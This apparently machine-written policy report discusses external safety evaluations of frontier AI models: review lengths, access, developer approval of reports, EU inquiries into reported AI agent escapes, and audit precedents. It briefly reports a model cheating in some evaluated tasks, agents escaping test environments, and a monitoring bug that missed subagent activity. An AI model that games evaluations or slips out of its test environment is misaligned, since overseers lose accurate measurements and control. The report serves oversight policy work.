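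In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. If KultureGeek's date is right, the companies took between 24 and 54 days to answer, depending on when in October each request went out. That is longer than the 21 days a company might get to answer an accusation.

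According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which cited anonymous sources, the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had therefore not yet issued preliminary findings in either case, and neither company had had to meet the 21-day limit.

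The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies at all, because the attacks took place during tests and the Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules to the test phase but will apply them if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company would need evidence about the effects in Europe to answer the first theory and evidence about its own risk assessments to answer the second, so it cannot prepare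 much of its reply until the preliminary findings show which one the Commission has chosen.

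## Proposed standards for time, access and reply

Evaluators, developers, governments and academics have proposed standards for outside reviews. Most proposals concern how to test a model, and few cover how long the test should last or how the developer should reply. A company accused under the AI Act has a right to at least 21 days to answer, but contracted evaluators have no comparable right to a minimum number of days with a model.

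### Who wrote the proposals and whom they bind

AEF-1 is a standard written by evaluators for evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind it, invited speakers from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the RAND Corporation to its launch. Evaluators know which restrictions spoil a test, but they would also benefit from the access the standard asks for. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. Adopting AEF-1 binds only the evaluator, so SecureBio can promise to ask for a model without safety filters, but the developer can refuse.

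Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign commit to following it, and those that don't must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The most relevant parts of the code's safety and security chapter are Appendix 3.4, which covers the people, time and resources for evaluations, and Appendix 3.5, which covers outside evaluators.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 gives advice on method, as does *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI (2026) describes the second document as the network's first best-practice guidance. The network's guidance covers tests that software can score. It excludes attacks on safeguards and most tests of agents, which are among the most time-consuming parts of a safety review.

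The table compares these four documents with the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

| | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | EU code of practice | OpenAI, May 2026 | International Network, July 2026 | Charnock and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binds evaluators that adopt it | Commits companies that sign it | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
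| Minimum time | SecureBio gives no number, but discloses how long it had access | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Absent | Absent | Continuous review |
| Access | Near-final model, and a version without safeguards on request | Adequate for the evaluation | Reasoning traces where the test needs them | Absent | Same as employees doing similar work |
| Draft to developer | Yes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes |
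| Redaction | Confidential or dangerous material, but not bad results | Absent | Absent | Absent | Sensitive material, but not bad results |
| Editorial control | Evaluator | Evaluator controls publication | Absent | Absent | Evaluator |
| Publication | Evaluator's own report, where appropriate | Developer gives available outside reports to the AI Office | List of what a report should contain | Advice on records and uncertainty | Detailed report at least every quarter |
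| Disagreement | Not mentioned by SecureBio | Absent | Absent | Absent | Company publishes its response and its reasons for rejecting advice |

The 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes approaches that its member companies use, so it is not binding. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide whether it needs one.

Governments have not agreed on what evaluators should publish either. AISI reports that participants at a meeting of the international network left open how much evaluators should share and how flexible a template for their reports should be. Disclosing methods can help other people check a result, but it can also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, suggests stating at least the purpose of the evaluation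 and the kind of use it represents. A test that imitates an ordinary customer provides little evidence of what an expert attacker could do.

### Where 20 business days comes from

Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU code, companies should give evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The word "most" lets a company argue that a particular test needs less time. None of the outside reviews with a published length, described earlier, lasted that long. METR's longest reviews took three weeks, or 15 business days, so the code's minimum is a third longer.

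Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company does not need them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. A company that held such a call and then gave the evaluators 20 business days would have to start at least eight weeks before launch, not counting the time needed to agree on a contract.

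There seems to be no published evidence for choosing 20 business days instead of 15 or 30. In the earlier example, with ten runs at once and three days of setup, reviewers could complete 540 runs in 15 business days, 750 in 20 and 1,170 in 30. If every run were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.56%, 0.4% and 0.26%. The bound falls gradually as the review period lengthens, with no sudden improvement at 20 days. The American patent figures show a similarly gradual effect.

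The amount of computing available to an evaluator can also matter more than the number of days. OpenAI cites AISI tests on simulated networks where raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. On a hypothetical connection limited to 100,000 tokens a minute, sixty attempts using the full 100 million tokens each would take 42 days, two weeks longer than the code's minimum. A developer could therefore follow the 20-day rule and still prevent a thorough test.

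Evaluators also need time to read the results. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the first estimate of the model's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful attempts, and the estimate was cut to about six hours. OpenAI gives this case as an example of why reports should explain such corrections. It also supports keeping the last days of a review free of further testing, since a report written before the human review would have given an estimate about twice as high.

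A minimum review period would be more useful if it had a clearly defined start. If it began when the developer sent the login details, three days of connection problems would leave the evaluator with 17 of the 20 business days. Starting it when the evaluator's software first ran properly on the model would give the developer a reason to fix the connection quickly.

Twenty days is still a sensible default. With a default in place, a company that offers five days has to explain why its case is unusual, rather than leaving the evaluator to explain why five days are too few. However, a 20-day review does not prove that the evaluator had enough time.

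### Doing some of the work before access begins

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets no minimum review period, but it considers *preregistration* best practice. Evaluators who preregister plan their experiments, get them approved and prepare a draft report before they connect the model. This could leave them more of the review period to run the tests and interpret the results.

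Preregistration could also make the developer's reply fairer. Suppose an evaluator plans to count an attack as successful if the model writes code that enters a test computer, even if the code then crashes. The developer could object to that rule before anyone knows the score. If it waited until after a bad result, readers would reasonably suspect that it was objecting because of the result. The evaluator could share the scoring rule with the developer without revealing the test questions.

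Following the network's advice on elicitation takes more time and more test material. The network recommends that evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five tasks, tune their prompts on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and keep the other 20 to 30% for the final measurement. If evaluators tuned and measured on the same tasks, their prompts could happen to suit those tasks and lead them to overestimate the model. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

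With 100 tasks, this leaves perhaps 25 for the final measurement. If the model tries each of the 25 once and fails them all, the result rules out only success rates above about 11%. Someone with a week to test a model may be tempted to use all 100 tasks for both purposes, which would make the result look more precise than it is. The network calls it an open question which steps an evaluator with little time or money should drop, but evaluators doing short reviews have to decide anyway.

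### The developer's right to approve a report

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One excerpt lets evaluators use their work in research publications if they first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything evaluators create or discover by using them.

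OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit its approval to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer. A company could therefore block an unwelcome report by not answering. Another excerpt exempts research results obtained from generally available versions of OpenAI's technology, so evaluators have the least freedom to publish before launch, when a warning could most affect the release.

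This conflicts with AEF-1. SecureBio says developers have no authority to redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If a contract allows publication only with the developer's approval, the evaluator can refuse to change its report but may be unable to publish it. SecureBio has published its own reports on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5, so the conflict does not always arise in practice. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research in November 2026 contains a similar protection for unfavourable findings.

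A deadline for approval would solve part of the problem. The contract could let the evaluator publish if the developer has not identified confidential material within ten business days. The EU code already sets a similar limit for independent researchers who test released models. A signatory cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is six weeks, less than half of Project Zero's 90 days.

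### Fixed, flexible or continuous reviews

A 20-day minimum makes sense only for a review with a beginning and an end. Charnock and colleagues compare three arrangements for reviews inside a company and conclude that the best one has no end date.

In a *fixed-duration review*, both sides agree on the length beforehand, as Anthropic and METR did for the three-week review in March 2026. The company knows how long it needs to provide staff, desks and supervision, and the evaluator can plan its other work. This may persuade a hesitant company to take part. But the parties must choose the length before the evaluator understands the systems, and someone who finds something unexpected on the second-last day may not investigate it for lack of time.

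A *flexible review* continues until the evaluator has met agreed criteria, such as completing a list of tests or answering each question with a certain level of confidence. It gives evaluators time to repair and repeat a failed test. It also makes costs harder to predict, and the parties may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. They could set a maximum length or require both sides to approve an extension. Requiring both sides to approve would give the company a veto, which it might use when the evaluator was close to an embarrassing finding.

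In a *continuous review*, evaluators stay at the company or keep long-term access to its systems. Charnock and colleagues point to similar arrangements in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and American bank supervisors maintain a constant presence at banks with assets above $500 billion. Evaluators who stay can watch systems change, investigate incidents without negotiating a new contract, and check whether repairs work. They also don't have to relearn the company's systems at each visit.

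The case for continuous review is strongest for monitoring, because companies often change their internal agents and the software that monitors them. Suppose evaluators visit for three weeks every quarter, and a change made during the ten-week gap between visits stops the monitoring of some agents. If the change is equally likely on any day of the gap, the fault will exist for five weeks on average before the next visit begins. With one three-week visit a year, the average is more than 24 weeks. A resident evaluator could start looking the same day but might still take weeks to notice the fault.

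One example of what evaluators might find is a bug METR identified at Anthropic, which caused the company's monitoring to miss all activity by subagents (agents that another agent launches to do part of its work). Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. The company did not need a long response period to correct a clear technical fault, and an evaluator still on site could test the repair the next day.

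Continuous reviews need many more evaluators. One resident evaluator staying all year would use about as much time as 17 three-week reviews. Giving six developers two residents each, the number the nuclear regulator sends to a plant, would require 12 qualified people, and the field has few. Residents may also become friendly with the staff they assess. Charnock et al. suggest that the residents' colleagues outside the company periodically check their findings. This would help with biased conclusions, but someone reading the report could not easily tell which questions a resident had stopped asking.

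Charnock and colleagues think the speed of AI progress probably already justifies continuous reviews. Where evaluators are scarce, they would accept regular, flexible reviews for now, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes. They also discuss unannounced visits, which nuclear, drug and food inspectors use to see a site under normal conditions. These visits would be hard to arrange if every inspector first needed security checks and a company laptop, but resident evaluators would already have both.

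The argument for resident teams rests mainly on two short pilots and on comparisons with other industries. The pilots show that outsiders can find faults in a developer's internal systems, but neither tested whether a resident team finds more per day of work than a visiting one. A fixed review may be just as good for a question that does not change, such as whether a released model can write a particular kind of attack, and may leave evaluators free to examine another company.

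### Assurance levels and annual audits

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, based on how much confidence a review can justify. The lowest, AAL-1, covers time-limited audits of a system. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. A few weeks of remote testing could therefore reach only the lower end of the scale, however carefully the evaluator worked.

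Levels of this kind could stop companies from presenting every outside review as equally reassuring. Without them, a developer that had ten days of testing through an API and one that had auditors inside for a year could both say that independent experts had examined their safety. But levels are harder to use for settling a dispute about time, because a developer can accept the lowest level and argue that it needs nothing more.

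Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to the provisions quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The law also requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This makes some outside scrutiny compulsory, which the voluntary standards cannot do. But a compliance auditor could confirm that a developer had published the required description without testing what its newest model can do.

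An annual audit can also miss whole models. A company that released a model every three months, roughly the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, would launch about four between audits.

### Quarterly reports and a public answer

Charnock and colleagues want resident evaluators to publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. It should cover what the evaluators examined, their findings and evidence, the main limitations, and any recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The interval matches the default in California's SB 53, which requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

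Developers would see the report before publication and could redact sensitive information, but they could not remove a finding merely because it made them look bad. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. METR's report on four companies in early 2026 did not meet this standard, because it omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

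The company would then publish a response that lists the recommendations it accepts, with a plan and a timetable, and gives reasons for rejecting the others. It would also report periodically on its progress. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. It asked outside assessors to review its own worst-case tests, because few organisations outside the large AI companies could run them. OpenAI says it recorded in a paper and the system card which recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Readers could judge those answers, but they relied on OpenAI to list the recommendations fairly.

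Charnock and colleagues describe the developer's chance to correct errors as "time-limited" without giving a number of days. If the developer took 60 days to comment on a quarterly report, the report would appear when the next quarter was two-thirds over. Five or ten business days would be more workable, especially if the evaluators had discussed each finding with the developer's engineers when they made it.

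### How other professions print a disagreement

Three older sets of rules give the reviewed party a chance to answer a draft and make the disagreement visible to readers.

American government auditors follow the US Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. They must obtain the responsible officials' views on the audit's findings, conclusions and recommendations, and include a copy or summary of those views in the report. If the officials comment only orally, the auditors write a summary and let the officials check it.

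If the officials dispute a finding, the auditors have to consider the objection. If it is valid and supported by evidence, they change the report. Otherwise, they explain in the report why they disagree. If officials refuse to comment or take unreasonably long, the auditors can still issue the report and state that they received no comments.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its Rule 4007 gives a firm 30 days to respond in writing to a draft inspection report, and the board can allow more. The board may revise the draft, leave it unchanged or continue the inspection. It must attach the firm's response to the final report, after removing information that the firm has reasonably identified as confidential. A firm that responded to the draft and still disagrees with the final report can ask the Securities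 and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, to review it.

The board also keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls out of the public report if the firm deals with them satisfactorily within 12 months. A similar rule for AI would keep details of a weak monitoring system private while the developer repaired it, and would give the developer a strong reason to finish. Twelve months would be too long, because the developer might replace the model several times before the public learned of the problem. The 90 days that software researchers allow would be a better starting point.

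Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for investigating air accidents. The country in charge of an investigation sends its draft final report to the other countries involved, such as those where the airline is based and where the aircraft was designed. They have 60 days to comment, unless the countries agree to extend the period. The country in charge must then change the report to reflect the substance of a comment or, if the commenting country prefers, append the comment. Appended comments are limited to specific technical points on which the countries could not agree.

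| Rule | Time to comment | What readers see if the two sides disagree | If no comment arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government auditing standards | A reasonable period | The officials' comments and the auditors' answer | The report appears and says so |
| PCAOB Rule 4007 | 30 days, or longer if the board allows | The firm's response, without confidential parts | The board can issue the report |
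| ICAO Annex 13 | 60 days, or longer by agreement | The other country's comments, if it wants them appended | The report appears |

A right to append comments works only if the publisher respects it. When Ethiopia issued its final report on the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, it did not append the current comments of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board published them on its own website. An AI developer could also publish its own comments, and so could an evaluator if its contract allowed it.

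The government auditing standards would suit AI reviews best, because readers see the objection and the auditors' answer together. Under the PCAOB's rule, a firm may write that an inspector misunderstood the evidence, but readers get no direct reply from the board. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, the public saw neither the company's comments nor the investigators' answers. The auditing standards would have required at least a summary of the company's views, but not a list of every change to the draft, so readers might still have wondered whether the investigators had softened a sentence under pressure.

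Each of these reviewers has more power than an AI evaluator. Government auditors work under a public mandate, the PCAOB can discipline audit firms, and a country investigating an accident does not need an airline's permission to publish. An AI evaluator would have to write the same rights into a contract with the company it examines.

### Objections from developers

The objection about delay probably has the best partial answer. Continuous reviewers can work while the company trains its models, so a release does not have to wait for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with tests that evaluators supply and developers run on their own checkpoints. That would be quick, but it would make evaluators depend partly on the developer again, which outside testing is meant to prevent.

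None of the proposals in the table covers what happens if evaluators find something serious the day before a launch. Charnock and colleagues would send the finding to a senior employee and then to the board, but the company would not have to postpone the release while the board considered it. The code's 20 business days have a similar weakness, because an evaluator could use them all and still not reach a conclusion. In Apollo Research's review of Opus 4.6, for example, an extra week would not have helped if the further experiments needed two months.

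Although confidentiality is a reason to keep evaluators out, it is also a reason to have them work at the company's offices, where they can use its laptops, work in a separate room and leave their notes behind for someone to check. Charnock and colleagues also propose waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners already must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can leave for a competitor at once.

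These precautions cannot keep a report out of court. An American federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer about such an order and ask the court to protect sensitive passages, but the court may refuse. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to live with this kind of risk, because an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would give no assurance.

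These standards do not settle who decides whether a redaction is legitimate. If a developer says that a paragraph would help attackers and the evaluator thinks it is only embarrassing, the evaluator can tell readers that the missing paragraph matters, but readers still cannot see it. The arbitration that Brundage and colleagues propose seems necessary, though the arbitrator would need technical knowledge and permission to read the secret material.

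Developers also complain about the staff time they need for security checks, supervision and answering questions. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce this work, much of which resembles what a company already does for a new employee. A developer could also reuse some of the evidence in its reports to California. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to far exceed the costs, but they give no estimate of either. The AI analysis alone used about $400,000 of computing credits during the six days at OpenAI, so a year could be expensive.

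The hardest objection to answer is that companies that volunteer for review risk bad publicity that others avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. More companies might then take part, but readers would lose the reports they most needed to see. A legal duty for all large developers would remove the disadvantage of volunteering. Illinois has imposed such a duty for compliance audits, but continuous reviews inside a company still depend on its consent.
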